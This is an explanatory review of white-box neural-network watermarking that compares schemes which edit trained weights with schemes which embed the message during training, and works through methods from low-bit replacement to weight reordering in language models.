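# White-box watermarking of neural networks: editing trained weights versus embedding during training

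## The ownership message, the secret key and the two meanings of "static" and "dynamic"

A white-box watermark is an ownership message hidden in a neural network. Anyone who has the secret key and can inspect the network's weights or internal activations can read it. The practice grew out of digital watermarking for images, audio and video, in which a faint pattern in the pixels or samples identifies the copyright holder. Uchida, Nagai and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to neural networks in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks*, to their knowledge for the first time. Researchers have since proposed many schemes, which fall into two classes. Weight-editing schemes change the weights of a trained network. Training-time schemes add a term to the training objective, so that the network learns its task and the message together.

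A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies it by a table of weights, adds offsets and passes each sum through a simple fixed function. The resulting numbers, called activations, are the input to the next layer. In an image classifier, the first layer takes in pixels and the last produces a score for each class. Training measures the error in those scores as a single number, the loss, and adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce it. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, often to adapt it to a new task.

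The weights are fixed after training, whereas the activations change with every input. Uchida and colleagues argue that large networks have many more weights than their task requires, and that many settings of those weights perform about equally well. The owner can therefore look for a setting that performs the task and also encodes the message under the secret key.

### A copied model file

A trained network is a file of numbers that can be expensive to produce but costs almost nothing to copy. *Hashed Watermark as a Filter*, by Yao, Song and Jin, cites an estimate of around $40 million for training GPT-4. A customer, an employee or an intruder can pass the file on, sell it or build a service on it, perhaps after a little fine-tuning. They can also delete any record of origin that an ordinary model file contains.

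Watermarking doesn't prevent theft. Boenisch (2020), in *A Systematic Review on Model Watermarking for Neural Networks*, assumes that owners may be unable to prevent theft entirely and treats the watermark as a way to respond afterwards. What the message must do depends on the response. If the owner only wants to recognise her own model, any mark will do. If she has licensed the model to ten firms and wants to know which one leaked it, each copy needs its own message. Proving ownership in court is harder still, because she has to persuade a stranger. Boenisch points out that a mark with no link to the owner's identity is of little use there; a digital signature in the message can supply that link.

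Papers sometimes confuse fingerprinting with watermarking. The standards body MPAI (2026) separates them by whether the method alters the weights, which only watermarking does. A fingerprint is a feature the network already has, such as its characteristic answers to certain questions, and it can reveal which family a model belongs to. But because the owner did not insert it, it cannot establish who owns a specific copy or distinguish a licensed deployment from a stolen one, according to *SEAL* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2025).

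### What the verifier can see, and how much the message holds

White-box reading assumes that the verifier has the model file. Dai and colleagues describe the typical case as a leaked checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) that the owner finds online. She can then look up any weight, or run the network on an input of her choice and record the outputs of the middle layers.

In black-box reading, the verifier can only send inputs and look at the final outputs, as any customer of an online service could. Most black-box schemes therefore rely on a backdoor. The owner trains the network to give unusual answers to secret trigger inputs, and later checks whether a suspect service gives the same answers.

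*EmbTracker* (2026) objects that full access to a suspect model is often unrealistic, since most people use models only through such services. The objection is fair, and it applies to every white-box scheme. If a copier keeps the model file on a private server, the owner has to obtain it, presumably through a legal process, before she can check for a white-box watermark. White-box access then lets her examine the network much more closely, and the watermark can usually carry more information.

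Multi-bit and zero-bit schemes differ in how much information the watermark carries. A multi-bit watermark is a string of N bits, so it can take any of 2^N values and encode a name, a serial number or a hash (a short, fixed-length digest of some longer text). A zero-bit watermark has one possible value, so the verifier learns only whether it is present. *DICTION* (Bellafqira and Coatrieux, 2025) describes black-box schemes as zero-bit and white-box schemes as multi-bit. This works as a rule of thumb but is too strict as a definition. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (Li, Wang and Barni, 2021) reports white-box methods of both kinds and says only that black-box methods are more often zero-bit. Dai and colleagues have since recovered multi-bit messages from language models through black-box access, using the scores the model assigns to a few chosen words.

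### Select, project, compare

White-box schemes look very different on the page, with their various matrices, transforms and auxiliary networks. Bellafqira and Coatrieux showed that reading the message comes down to the same few steps in each of the schemes they analysed. The verifier selects some numbers from the network, turns them into bits, and compares the bits with the owner's message b. In symbols, a correctly marked network M satisfies

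Proj(Ext(M, K₁), K₂) = b

Ext (extraction) selects numbers from the network. Its key K₁ determines which ones, such as the weights at certain positions or the activations of a certain layer on certain secret inputs. Proj (projection) maps those numbers to bits using a secret K₂, which is a random matrix in the simplest schemes.

Suppose, for example, that K₁ selects three weights, 0.2, −0.1 and 0.4, and the message has two bits. K₂ holds three multipliers for each bit. For the first bit they are 1, −2 and 0.5. Multiplying each weight by its multiplier and adding the results gives 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6, which is positive, so the bit is 1. For the second bit the multipliers are 0.5, 2 and −1, and the sum is 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.5, which is negative, so the bit is 0. If the owner's message is 11, she has to change the weights. Lowering the third weight from 0.4 to −0.2 changes the sums to 0.3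 and 0.1, which makes both bits 1.

The trouble is that the third weight was presumably at 0.4 for a reason. A weight-editing scheme makes a change of this kind directly and has to keep it small, or repair the damage afterwards. A training-time scheme leaves the search to the training algorithm. It minimises a combined loss

E = E₀ + λ · δ(Proj(Ext(M, K₁), K₂), b)

in which E₀ is the ordinary loss for the task, δ measures how far the projected values lie from the wanted bits, and λ sets how much the message counts relative to the task. The network then drifts toward weights that satisfy both demands.

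Bellafqira and Coatrieux present their framework as covering all existing white-box schemes. Its equation for reading a watermark does seem to apply to both classes, but it defines embedding as the addition of a loss term, which schemes that edit trained weights don't have.

In this framework, the key has to stay secret. Designers normally assume that an attacker knows the method. Dai and colleagues, for instance, publish their algorithms and keep secret only the chosen inputs and the vectors that represent the bits. An attacker who also learns the key knows exactly which numbers to disturb.

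Comparison is the last step. The usual measure is the bit error rate, or BER:

BER = (number of bits read wrongly) / (number of bits in the message)

A BER of 0 means that every bit is correct. The wrong key or an unmarked network would give a BER of about 0.5, since each bit would match the owner's message half the time by chance. At a BER of 0.3, a 256-bit message has about 77 wrong bits and is useless as text, but chance alone would give about 128, so the result is still some evidence that the mark was there. Researchers choose different limits on how much error to tolerate. Yao and colleagues accept an ownership claim on a 256-bit message when at least 88.29% of the bits match (a BER of about 0.12 or less), while Dai and colleagues require every bit to match.

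### Six requirements

Bellafqira and Coatrieux list six properties that a scheme needs: fidelity, capacity, robustness, security, integrity and efficiency. Most papers use a similar list, though the wording varies.

Fidelity means that the marked network performs its task about as well as it would have without the mark. Uchida and colleagues defined it by performance alone because a network's weights, unlike a watermarked photograph, don't have to look like the original. Capacity is the number of bits the owner can embed and read back. Robustness is how well the message survives changes to the model. The standard tests are fine-tuning, pruning (setting the smallest weights to zero) and overwriting, in which an attacker embeds a second message by the same method to try to destroy the first.

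These three conflict with one another, and Li and colleagues draw them as the corners of a triangle. Spreading each message bit thinly over many weights is the obvious way to make it sturdier without hurting the network's performance on its task, but this soon uses up the room for other bits. Error-correcting codes add redundant bits so that the verifier can repair a few errors, but those bits take up space too.

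Bellafqira and Coatrieux use "security" to mean that an outsider without the key should not be able to tell that the network carries a mark. Boenisch calls this secrecy, which is the better name because other authors use "security" more broadly. Li and colleagues, for example, call a watermark secure if a deliberate attacker can destroy it only by seriously degrading the model. The distinction matters when comparing results, because a mark could be easy to detect and still very hard to remove.

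A scheme has integrity if the verifier rarely finds the owner's message in a network that never contained it. Boenisch gives the limiting case of a test that labels every model stolen, which catches every theft but also flags every honest developer's model. False alarms are a practical danger for schemes whose projection is itself a small neural network, since the projection can learn to output b for any input. For multi-bit schemes, Li and colleagues instead use "integrity" to mean a BER of zero or nearly zero on an unmodified network.

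Efficiency, finally, is the computing cost of writing and reading the message.

Uchida and colleagues named the other five requirements in 2017. *DeepSigns* (Darvish Rouhani, Chen and Koushanfar, 2018) added integrity because false proofs of ownership would defeat the purpose of watermarking. The new industry standards leave it out. For a message of a given size, MPAI's watermarking specification covers imperceptibility, robustness and the computation required. A companion specification, which IEEE (2026) has adopted as IEEE 3309-2026, covers detection after modification, the computation required and the effect on the network's performance, so a scheme could do well under both and still produce false proofs of ownership.

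### Static and dynamic

Papers on white-box watermarking often sort schemes into "static" and "dynamic", but they use these terms in at least two incompatible ways, sometimes within a single paper.

In the older usage, the terms describe where the verifier reads the message. Darvish Rouhani and colleagues called weights the static content of a network, because they do not vary while it runs, and activations its dynamic content, because they depend on the input. Li and colleagues used this distinction to classify watermarking schemes. In a static scheme, the verifier reads the message directly from the weights. In a dynamic scheme, she feeds the network chosen inputs and reads the message from its activations or final output. A white-box scheme can therefore be either, but a black-box scheme is always dynamic.

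*Spread-Transform Dither Modulation Watermarking of Deep Neural Network* (Li, Tondi and Barni, 2020) had already distinguished between weights and responses to trigger inputs, though it tied "dynamic" more closely to final outputs. *ChainMarks* (Choi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction.

Bellafqira and Coatrieux follow this usage when they review earlier work, but they redefine both words at the start of their framework section. There, static methods directly modify the weights of a trained model, and dynamic methods insert the message during training. Among the dynamic methods they cite the scheme of Uchida and colleagues, which adds its message through the loss. The same scheme comes first under the next heading, "Static White-Box Watermarking Schemes", where it counts as static because the verifier reads the message from the weights. Two later schemes, RIGA and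 ResEncrypt, are also classed as dynamic and then as static. Their 2022 preprint of *DICTION* contains the same switch, so it did not arise in late editing.

Bellafqira and Coatrieux write that, as far as they know, DeepSigns is the only dynamic white-box scheme besides their own. This is at least plausible for the image-classification literature they survey if "dynamic" means that the verifier reads activations, but their own citations contradict it if "dynamic" means that the owner embeds the message during training.

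The confusion probably arose because Li and colleagues assumed in their survey that nobody could sensibly write a message by directly changing finished weights, since the effect on performance would be hard to predict. They therefore took embedding to mean training, and classified schemes only by where the message is read. But a few researchers, including Feng and Zhang in 2020, were already editing weights, and "static" must have seemed the natural label when people needed one for those schemes.

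The terms also have two other meanings. *Protecting Deep Neural Network Intellectual Property with Chaos-Based White-Box Watermarking* (Sangeeth, Nicolazzo and colleagues, 2025) defines static methods as those that alter weights or activations and uses "dynamic" only for the network's outputs. However, its literature review lists DeepSigns as dynamic, even though the DeepSigns mark is activation-based. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), a static watermark stays fixed for the life of the model, while a dynamic one is continually updated.

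It is easier to drop the words "static" and "dynamic" and ask separately how the owner wrote the message and where the verifier reads it. At least one scheme exists for each combination of answers.

| How the owner writes the message | Read from weights | Read from activations |
|---|---|---|
| Weight editing: change the weights of a trained network directly | Feng and Zhang's scheme | SEAL, by Dai and colleagues |
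| Training-time: add a term to the loss | The scheme of Uchida and colleagues | DeepSigns, by Darvish Rouhani and colleagues |

Feng and Zhang's scheme is static in both main senses and DeepSigns is dynamic in both, so the labels are unambiguous for these two. Uchida's scheme is static in where the message is read and dynamic in how it is written. SEAL is the reverse, because the owner edits weights but the verifier reads activations. It starts with facts the language model has already learned, such as Paris being the capital of France, and works out small shifts in the activations for "Paris" and its counterparts that would encode the message bits. It then solves a system of linear equations for the weight change that produces those shifts.

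A few cases are hard to assign to one row. Fine-tuning is the most common source of doubt, because a training-time scheme may start with a trained network. Uchida and colleagues' loss term works during training from scratch, during fine-tuning, and during retraining of a model on its own predictions when the original labels are unavailable. All three count as training-time embedding, because the loss term embeds the message.

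Conversely, some weight-editing schemes use training afterwards to repair the damage from the edit. Feng and Zhang write their bits into a transformed selection of weights and then, according to Bellafqira and Coatrieux, fine-tune the remaining weights to restore accuracy. Sangeeth and colleagues add a small pseudo-random sequence to the weights of one layer and then fine-tune the model with its ordinary loss. Both schemes count as weight editing because the message is in place before fine-tuning begins. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) edits the weights without any retraining or fine-tuning.

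The hardest scheme to categorize is Tartaglione and colleagues', which sets a secret subset of weights to carry the mark, then freezes them while the rest of the network trains. Bellafqira and Coatrieux classify it as parameter modification. That seems right, since the scheme doesn't use a loss term to embed the message, but the training that follows does far more than repair a finished model.

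## Editing the weights of an already trained network

To embed a message in a trained network, the owner changes some of its weights slightly and hopes that the network still works as well as before. Most of the methods come straight from image watermarking. They differ mainly in how far they move each weight, which also determines how much disturbance the message can later survive.

### Replacing the lowest bits

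The simplest edit overwrites the least significant digits of the weights with a message. Computers often store a weight as a 32-bit number, with one bit for the sign, eight for the scale and 23 for the digits, from most to least significant. Flipping the last bit changes the weight by at most about one part in eight million, so a message written there has practically no effect on the network.

*Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) tests the limits of this approach for stealing data rather than proving ownership. In the paper's scenario, a malicious supplier of training software wants to smuggle a customer's private data out inside the finished model. The supplier's code trains the model normally, compresses and encrypts part of the training data, and writes the result into the lowest bits of every weight. Anyone who later obtains the model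 file can read those bits back without error. An ownership message could be stored in the same bits.

The low-order bits of trained weights can hold a lot of added data. Song and colleagues replaced the lowest 18 bits of each weight in an image classifier with 460,000 weights, which gave them 8.3 million bits. This left only five of the 23 mantissa bits intact, so a weight could change by up to about 3%, but accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, fell only from 92.89% to 92.75%. A linear text classifier with 2.6 million weights held 57 million bits, enough for 70% of its training documents in compressed form, and lost no accuracy. When the task had more than two classes, accuracy dropped sharply beyond 20 bits per weight.

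An ownership message needs perhaps a few hundred bits, which easily fit in the low-order bits of the weights. But a thief can overwrite those bits with random digits, without the key or any training data, and should lose about as little accuracy as the owner did when embedding the message. He may even erase it unintentionally, because saving the weights in a common 16-bit format discards at least the lowest 13 bits, and further training scrambles them.

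Song and colleagues also proposed two other white-box encodings, and Bellafqira and Coatrieux list all three as parameter modification. Only the low-bit method is an edit. In correlated-value encoding, the supplier adds a term to the loss:

C = −λ · |corr(θ, s)|

Here θ is the list of weights, s is a list of secret values and corr is the ordinary correlation coefficient. Training lowers the loss, and in doing so raises the correlation between the weights and the secret. Sign encoding reads a positive weight as 1 and a negative weight as 0, and adds a penalty for each weight with the wrong sign:

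P = (λ/ℓ) · Σ max(0, −θᵢsᵢ)

where ℓ is the number of weights and each sᵢ is +1 or −1. Both encodings work through the loss during training, so they are training-time schemes. They also behave differently from the edit. Sign encoding holds at most one bit per weight, and training does not get every sign right. At its stronger setting it cost 0.58 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the stronger correlated-value setting cost 1.80.

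### Quantisation index modulation

To make a message survive small disturbances, the owner has to move the weights further. Quantisation index modulation keeps that movement as short as possible. *Digital Watermarking for Protecting Convolutional Neural Networks* credits the method to Chen and Wornell, who developed it for embedding data, and applies it directly to network weights. The paper argues that weights, like pixels, are redundant, so a method that works for images should work for networks too.

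The method lays two interleaved grids over the number line. In the notation of Li and colleagues, with a step of Δ,

bit 0 uses the points kΔ, and bit 1 uses the points kΔ + Δ/2

for every whole number k. The owner moves each selected weight to the nearest point on the grid for the bit she wants. To read the bit, she finds the nearest point on either grid and notes which grid it belongs to.

Suppose the step is 0.02 and the weight is 0.137. To write a 0, the owner moves the weight to the nearest multiple of 0.02, which is 0.14. To write a 1, the owner moves it to the nearest point halfway between two multiples, which is 0.13. If the owner writes a 0, the reader still gets a 0 as long as later changes move the weight by less than 0.005, which is half the distance from 0.14 to the nearest points for bit 1, 0.13 and 0.15.

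A larger step gives more tolerance, but the owner has to make larger changes:

| Step Δ | 0.137 becomes, for bit 0 | 0.137 becomes, for bit 1 | Largest change the owner may have to make (Δ/2) | Later shift must stay below (Δ/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The tolerance is half the largest change for any step Δ. If the original weights are spread evenly between the grid points, the average squared change is Δ²/12, so doubling the step quadruples it but only doubles the tolerance.

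Whether a step is large depends on the range of the weights. In a layer that *Coded DNN Watermark* (Yasui, Tanaka and colleagues, 2022) uses for a related scheme, the weights start out between −0.02665 and 0.02665. A step of 0.02 would leave only five grid points in that range, three for bit 0 and two for bit 1, and rounding to them would erase most of the differences between weights. The owner would need a much smaller step, and the message would then survive only correspondingly smaller changes to the weights.

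The grids always have a suitable point close by, so the owner never has to move a large positive value below zero to change a bit, as she might when the message is read from the sign of a weighted sum. She also doesn't need the original weights to read the message. Spread-transform dither modulation, a training-time scheme, uses the same pair of grids.

Ordinary rounding is irreversible because 0.137 and 0.143 both become 0.14, and the marked file doesn't record the original value. *Reversible Quantization Index Modulation for Static Deep Neural Network Watermarking* (2023) adapts the method so that the owner can restore the original weights exactly after extracting the message. This could matter where even a tiny change in the outputs is unacceptable, because an authorised user could remove the mark before running the network.

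### Marking a transform of the weights

If a watermark makes every weight in a layer a multiple of 0.01, a histogram will show it. Image watermarking often marks a transform of the pixel values instead of the values themselves, and several network schemes do the same with weights.

The usual choice is the discrete cosine transform, which is also used in JPEG compression. It turns a list of n numbers into n coefficients, each measuring how strongly a wave of one frequency is present in the list. The inverse transform turns the coefficients back into the original numbers. For a list of two, the coefficients are the sum and the difference, each divided by √2, so the weights 0.10 and 0.06 give 0.1131 and 0.0283. To write a 1 into the first coefficient with a step of 0.02, the owner moves it to 0.11. The inverse transform then gives weights of about 0.0978 and 0.0578. Both have fallen by 0.0022,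 and neither lies on the grid. In a longer list, a change to one coefficient spreads over nearly all the selected weights.

This makes the mark harder to see but not much sturdier. The transform preserves the total squared size of any change, so if fine-tuning moves each weight by a random amount, the coefficients move by about the same amount on average. A better choice of frequencies might help. *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025) uses frequency components that stay stable during fine-tuning, taken from the network's filters (the small blocks of weights that a convolutional layer slides across an image).

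Kuribayashi and several co-authors combined the cosine transform with quantisation index modulation in 2021. They aimed at a common situation in which a developer takes a public image classifier, removes its last layers and attaches new ones for a different task. The new layers are fully connected, meaning that each unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. Pieced together from later descriptions, the procedure is as follows:

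1. A secret key selects weights from a new fully connected layer.
2. The cosine transform converts them into coefficients.
3. The owner moves the coefficients to the grid points for her message bits.
4. The inverse transform produces the marked weights, which replace the originals.
5. The developer fine-tunes the network, and the embedding software corrects the marked weights after each epoch (one pass through the training data).

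The descriptions differ on the last step. Li and colleagues say only that fine-tuning the marked layer and the convolutional blocks before it limits the effect on accuracy. Kuribayashi, Yasui and colleagues (2021), in *Immunization of Pruning Attack in DNN Watermarking Using Constant Weight Code*, describe embedding as assigning the weights initially and correcting them at every epoch. *White Box Watermarking for Convolution Layers in Fine-Tuning Model* (2023) first says that training does not update the selected weights, and a few lines later that the operation corrects their change at each epoch, but the weights carry the message at the end either way.

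Bellafqira and Coatrieux classify the scheme as parameter modification, which is fair in that the owner sets the weights directly and adds no loss term. However, while most of the network is already trained, the layer that receives the mark is new, so the owner is changing that layer's starting point rather than editing trained weights. *White Box Watermarking for Convolution Layers in Fine-Tuning Model* argues that training from the shifted starting point should find another of the many good settings of the weights.

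Accuracy figures from a later method by the same group support that argument. Yasui and colleagues dropped the grids and used the size of each weight instead. They use a constant weight code to convert the message into a longer string with a fixed number of ones. A 128-bit message, for example, becomes a 722-bit string with exactly 20 ones. Each 1 requires a weight whose absolute value is at least a high threshold T₁, and each 0 requires one whose absolute value is at most a low threshold T₀. The decoder reads the 20 largest of the 722 selected weights, by absolute value, as ones and the rest as zeros. Pruning mostly removes small weights, which represent zeros anyway.

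They tested this on photographs of 17 categories of flowers, with new layers attached to two standard classifiers, VGG16 and ResNet50. The figures are averages of ten trials, and the range covers four versions of the code.

| Base network | Test accuracy without a mark | Test accuracy with a 128-bit mark |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 90.71% | 90.29% to 90.88% |
| ResNet50 | 92.88% | 93.00% to 93.82% |

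The differences are small and go in both directions, so they look like ordinary variation between training runs. This is expected, because the watermark uses only 722 of the more than two million weights in the marked layer of the VGG16 version, about 0.03%, and the other weights had the whole of training to adapt. The result is good evidence that a new layer can be marked with little effect on performance, but weaker evidence that a finished layer can be changed without further training.

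Choosing the thresholds involves the same compromise as choosing the step. Yasui and colleagues note that a wider gap between T₀ and T₁ protects the bits better but changes the weights more, and can make the mark visible in their distribution. The mark's location is also a weakness, because anyone who replaces the fully connected layers for another task removes the mark too. The 2023 paper therefore extends the method to convolutional layers.

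### Repairing the damage by fine-tuning

Feng and Zhang's scheme from 2020 is closer to a true edit of a finished network. Bellafqira and Coatrieux describe it in five steps:

1. Select weights at random.
2. Apply an orthogonal transform, a family that includes the standard form of the cosine transform.
3. Embed the message by binarising the resulting coefficients.
4. Invert the transform to get the marked weights.
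5. Fine-tune the unmarked weights to restore accuracy.

Binarising normally means setting each number to one of two values. If that is what happens here, many coefficients change more than they would if rounded to the nearest point on a fine grid, which would explain why the scheme needs a repair step. The repair doesn't change the marked weights, so the owner can train for as long as she likes without damaging her message.

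This kind of compensation means that many "edits" still involve training, so the owner needs suitable data, computing hardware and a working training setup. That is a small burden for a company that has just trained the model, but it may be a serious one for a company that bought the model or no longer has the right to use the data. Low-bit replacement and plain quantisation need no training, but the owner has to accept whatever accuracy is left after the edit.

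The chaos-based scheme that Sangeeth and colleagues published in December 2025 also edits first and repairs afterwards. It generates its sequence with the logistic map, a simple formula whose output looks random:

xₙ₊₁ = r · xₙ · (1 − xₙ)

With their settings of r = 3.9 and x₀ = 0.5, the sequence begins 0.5, 0.975, 0.095, 0.336, 0.869. The owner multiplies each value by a small constant ε, 0.01 in their case, and adds the result to the corresponding weight in one layer of a trained network, so the first weight rises by 0.005 and the second by 0.00975. She then fine-tunes the model on its original training data with the ordinary loss, at a tenth of the original learning rate.

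Accuracy fell from 73.26% to 72.79% on CIFAR-10 and rose from 99.45% to 99.57% on the handwritten digits of MNIST. The changes are small, but 73% is a low starting point for CIFAR-10. Song and colleagues' classifier had reached almost 93% eight years earlier, so it is unclear how much the accuracy of a stronger network would change.

The repair step in Sangeeth and colleagues' procedure uses the original training data, although they conclude that their approach doesn't require it. They also don't mention freezing the marked weights during this step, so the fine-tuning presumably degrades the sequence as it restores accuracy.

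Reading the mark is more awkward than with quantisation because the owner needs a reference copy of the network. The owner subtracts the reference weights from those of the suspect model and looks for the sequence in the difference. The published equation uses the watermarked model as the reference, which can't be right as it stands, because the sequence is present in both models and cancels out. An exact stolen copy would give a difference of zero everywhere. Subtracting the original, unmarked weights would leave the sequence plus any later changes to the weights. This may be the intended method, although the paper's conclusion again describes the reference as a watermarked model.

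A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and varies the best candidates found, then searches for values of r, x₀ and ε that reproduce the difference. For the MNIST model it returned r = 3.9113, x₀ = 0.4973 and ε = 0.0112. Sangeeth and colleagues consider this a successful match because these values are close to the true ones, while a model with an unrelated sequence gave values much further from them.

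But closeness means little in a chaotic system, where tiny differences grow quickly. The sixteenth value of the sequence is about 0.41 with the true parameters and about 0.86 with the recovered ones, and the two sequences have little in common from there on. The marked layer needs one value for every weight, so the recovered parameters don't reproduce most of the owner's sequence. The owner already knows the true parameters, so she could run a simpler and more convincing test: skip the search, generate the exact sequence and measure its correlation with the difference.

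The scheme also has no direct way to encode a name or serial number, because the sequence itself is the mark. Sangeeth and colleagues warn that the mark is hard to recover if ε is too small, and that too large a value may reduce accuracy or reveal the mark.

### Marks set before training

Tartaglione and colleagues reverse the order. They set the marked weights first and train the rest of the network around them. Li and colleagues classify the result as zero-bit, although the mark is a list of real numbers between 0 and 1. A pseudorandom generator chooses positions throughout the network, and a mark value b becomes the weight

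w = 2σ(b − 0.5) + μ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the network's random starting weights. If μ is 0 and σ is 0.05, a mark value of 0.8 becomes a weight of 0.03. The verifier reverses the calculation, 0.03/0.1 + 0.5, and gets 0.8 back. Every marked weight lies within one standard deviation of the mean, so none stands out by its size.

Training then updates only the unmarked weights. An additional procedure makes the network depend on the marked weights. At each update, the software makes several copies of the network and adds random noise to the marked weights in each copy. It then adjusts the unmarked weights to lower the loss of the real network and raise the loss of the noisy copies. The finished network should perform well with the marked weights as they are and worse if anyone changes them. Later fine-tuning then tends to leave the marked weights in place.

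Tartaglione and colleagues used 0.4% of the weights for the mark. In the results that Li and colleagues reproduce, test error rose from 0.78% with no noisy copies to 0.85% with 16 on MNIST, and from 7.14% with none to 7.29% with four on CIFAR-10. The extra protection reduced accuracy only slightly, at least on these small tasks, though every noisy copy adds computation during training.

This is a boundary case because the noisy copies change the training objective. But the change only protects the mark, and training does not have to find weights that encode it.

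*Robust and Large-Payload DNN Watermarking via Fixed, Distribution-Optimized, Weights* (2022) extends the idea to multi-bit messages. It spreads the message over weights at positions that depend on a secret key and keeps those weights fixed during training. It also chooses their distribution to make them as hard as possible to distinguish from the rest. Both schemes give the remaining weights the whole of training to adapt, which is probably the least disruptive way to accommodate fixed values. But the owner of an already trained network would have to retrain it from scratch to use either scheme as described.

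## Editing the weights of large language models without training

Repairing an edit by fine-tuning takes little compute for a small image classifier but a lot for a language model with billions of weights. Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues (2023) argue in *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* that any method that optimises the weights becomes computationally infeasible at that size, particularly with many recipients. An owner who marks each copy differently to trace leaks would have to train once per recipient.

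*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) considers owners who ship the same checkpoint to many licensees, and describes training a separate model for each as prohibitively expensive. Its solution still requires training, but the owner trains a set of small add-on modules only once and combines them differently for each licensee.

*EditMark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) embeds a message in a language model by editing the weights of a single layer. In tests with 32-bit messages on five models of up to eight billion weights, a method based on fine-tuning took 6,875 seconds on average, while the edit took less than 20. At those speeds, marking a thousand copies one after another would take about 80 days by fine-tuning and less than six hours by editing. EditMark is a black-box watermark because the verifier reads the message from the model's answers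 to questions with many correct answers, such as a request for five whole numbers that satisfy an inequality.

Several white-box methods also avoid training. Without a repair step, they need edits that hardly affect the model in the first place.

### Choosing among equivalent arrangements

Many different weight files describe exactly the same network. Fernandez and colleagues give each customer one of these files, and the choice of file encodes a message.

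Their method targets the transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which combine information from different words in a text, and feed-forward layers, which process each word separately. In its basic form, a feed-forward layer computes

FFN(h) = ReLU(hW₁ + b₁)W₂ + b₂

Here h is the list of numbers entering the layer, W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights, b₁ and b₂ are lists of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose the layer has two neurons, the input is the single number 3 and b₂ is 0:

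| | Incoming weight | Offset | Value for input 3 | Outgoing weight | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 2 | −1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Neuron B | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 |

The output is 2.5 + 12 = 14.5. If the owner stores neuron B first, and moves its incoming weight, offset and outgoing weight together, the layer adds 12 + 2.5 and gets the same result. The results match for any input because the order of addition doesn't change a sum. Storing A first could stand for 0, and storing B first for 1.

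Larger layers have far more possible orders; ten neurons have more than 3.6 million. The owner draws 256 of these orders at random and numbers them from 0 to 255, so choosing one of them encodes one byte (eight bits). Attention layers have several parallel units called heads, which she can reorder in the same way.

The owner can also rescale the weights without changing the model's output. Transformers normalise the numbers entering each layer and multiply each one by a learned gain. If the owner multiplies a gain by 10 and divides the weights that receive its output by 10, the two changes cancel. Fernandez and colleagues drew such factors at random between 0.1 and 10.

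A further change works inside the attention heads. A head measures how relevant one word is to another by multiplying a "query" vector for the first by a "key" vector for the second. The owner picks an invertible matrix P and changes the weights that produce the two vectors:

W_Q′ = W_Q P and W_K′ = W_K (Pᵀ)⁻¹

The product of query and key then contains P · P⁻¹, which cancels. For example, the query (1, 0) and the key (3, 4) have the product 1 · 3 + 0 · 4 = 3. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−4, 3), and the product is still 3.

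Which P the owner can use depends on the model's design. The Llama models in the experiments rotate queries and keys to record each word's position, which limits P to rotating and rescaling pairs of numbers. Fernandez (2025), in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, notes that normalising the queries and keys also affects how the owner can apply P.

To read a byte, the owner applies each of the 256 candidate changes to her original weights and compares the results with the suspect model. The closest match, by mean squared difference, gives the byte. In the two-neuron example, the original incoming weights are 2 and 1. If the suspect file contains 1.1 and 1.9, the squared differences add up to 1.62 for the original order but only 0.02 for the swapped order, so the owner reads a 1. She then looks for the customer whose message differs from the extracted one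 in the fewest bytes. Even a badly damaged message can identify the customer. Fernandez and colleagues put the probability that eight of 64 bytes match by chance at about 10⁻⁸.

They measured the effect on a 7-billion-weight Llama model by comparing its most likely next token (a word or part of a word) before and after watermarking, over 1,000 passages of 256 tokens each. They also timed how long embedding the watermark took on ordinary processors, without a graphics card.

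| Change | Message in the 7B model | Predicted tokens that differ | Time to mark the 7B model | Time to mark the 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | 64 bytes | 0.20% | 3.5 s | 37.1 s |
| Rotating queries and keys | 32 bytes | 0.18% | 7.4 s | 106.0 s |
| Rescaling | 64 bytes | 0.24% | 2.7 s | 17.5 s |
| All combined | 160 bytes | 1.77% | not reported | not reported |

In exact arithmetic, none of the predictions would differ. Fernandez and colleagues attribute the differences to storing the weights as 16-bit numbers. But reordering doesn't round any weight, so those differences presumably arise because the computer adds the same numbers in a different order and rounds along the way. The researchers report no benchmark scores, but tiny rounding differences should change a prediction only when two tokens were almost equally likely, so the loss of quality is probably negligible.

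Reordering the weights largely avoids the compromise in quantisation index modulation, where a message that tolerates larger disturbances also reduces accuracy more. It can put a different weight in a given position, so the reordered versions are far apart even though they all compute the same thing. However, a thief who knows the method can reorder the weights again, also without losing accuracy. Fernandez and colleagues concede that the owner would then know that the model is an unauthorised copy, but not who leaked it.

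The owner has to store the original weights, the candidate changes for every layer and each customer's message. Reading a message from the 7B model takes 6 to 32 seconds per type of change if she compares only 100 rows of each table, and around 20 minutes if she compares the full tables.

### Adding or subtracting one in a quantised model

Models that run on phones and other small devices are usually quantised, meaning small whole numbers replace the original weights. Four-bit storage leaves about 15 values, from −7 to 7, so the smallest edit is 1/7 of the largest weight, compared with 1/127 for eight-bit storage.

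In *EmMark*, Zhang and Koushanfar (2024) found that when an earlier scheme, SpecMark, was applied to models whose weights are stored as whole numbers, the verifier recovered none of the message. SpecMark makes small changes to the cosine transform of the weights, and these are too small to move any weight to the next whole number.

EmMark edits the whole numbers directly. It codes each message bit b as +1 or −1 and adds it to one weight:

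W′ = W + b

Most of the method concerns which weights to change. EmMark gives each weight a score and prefers the lowest:

S = α · |b / W| + β · |max(A) / (A_c − min(A))|

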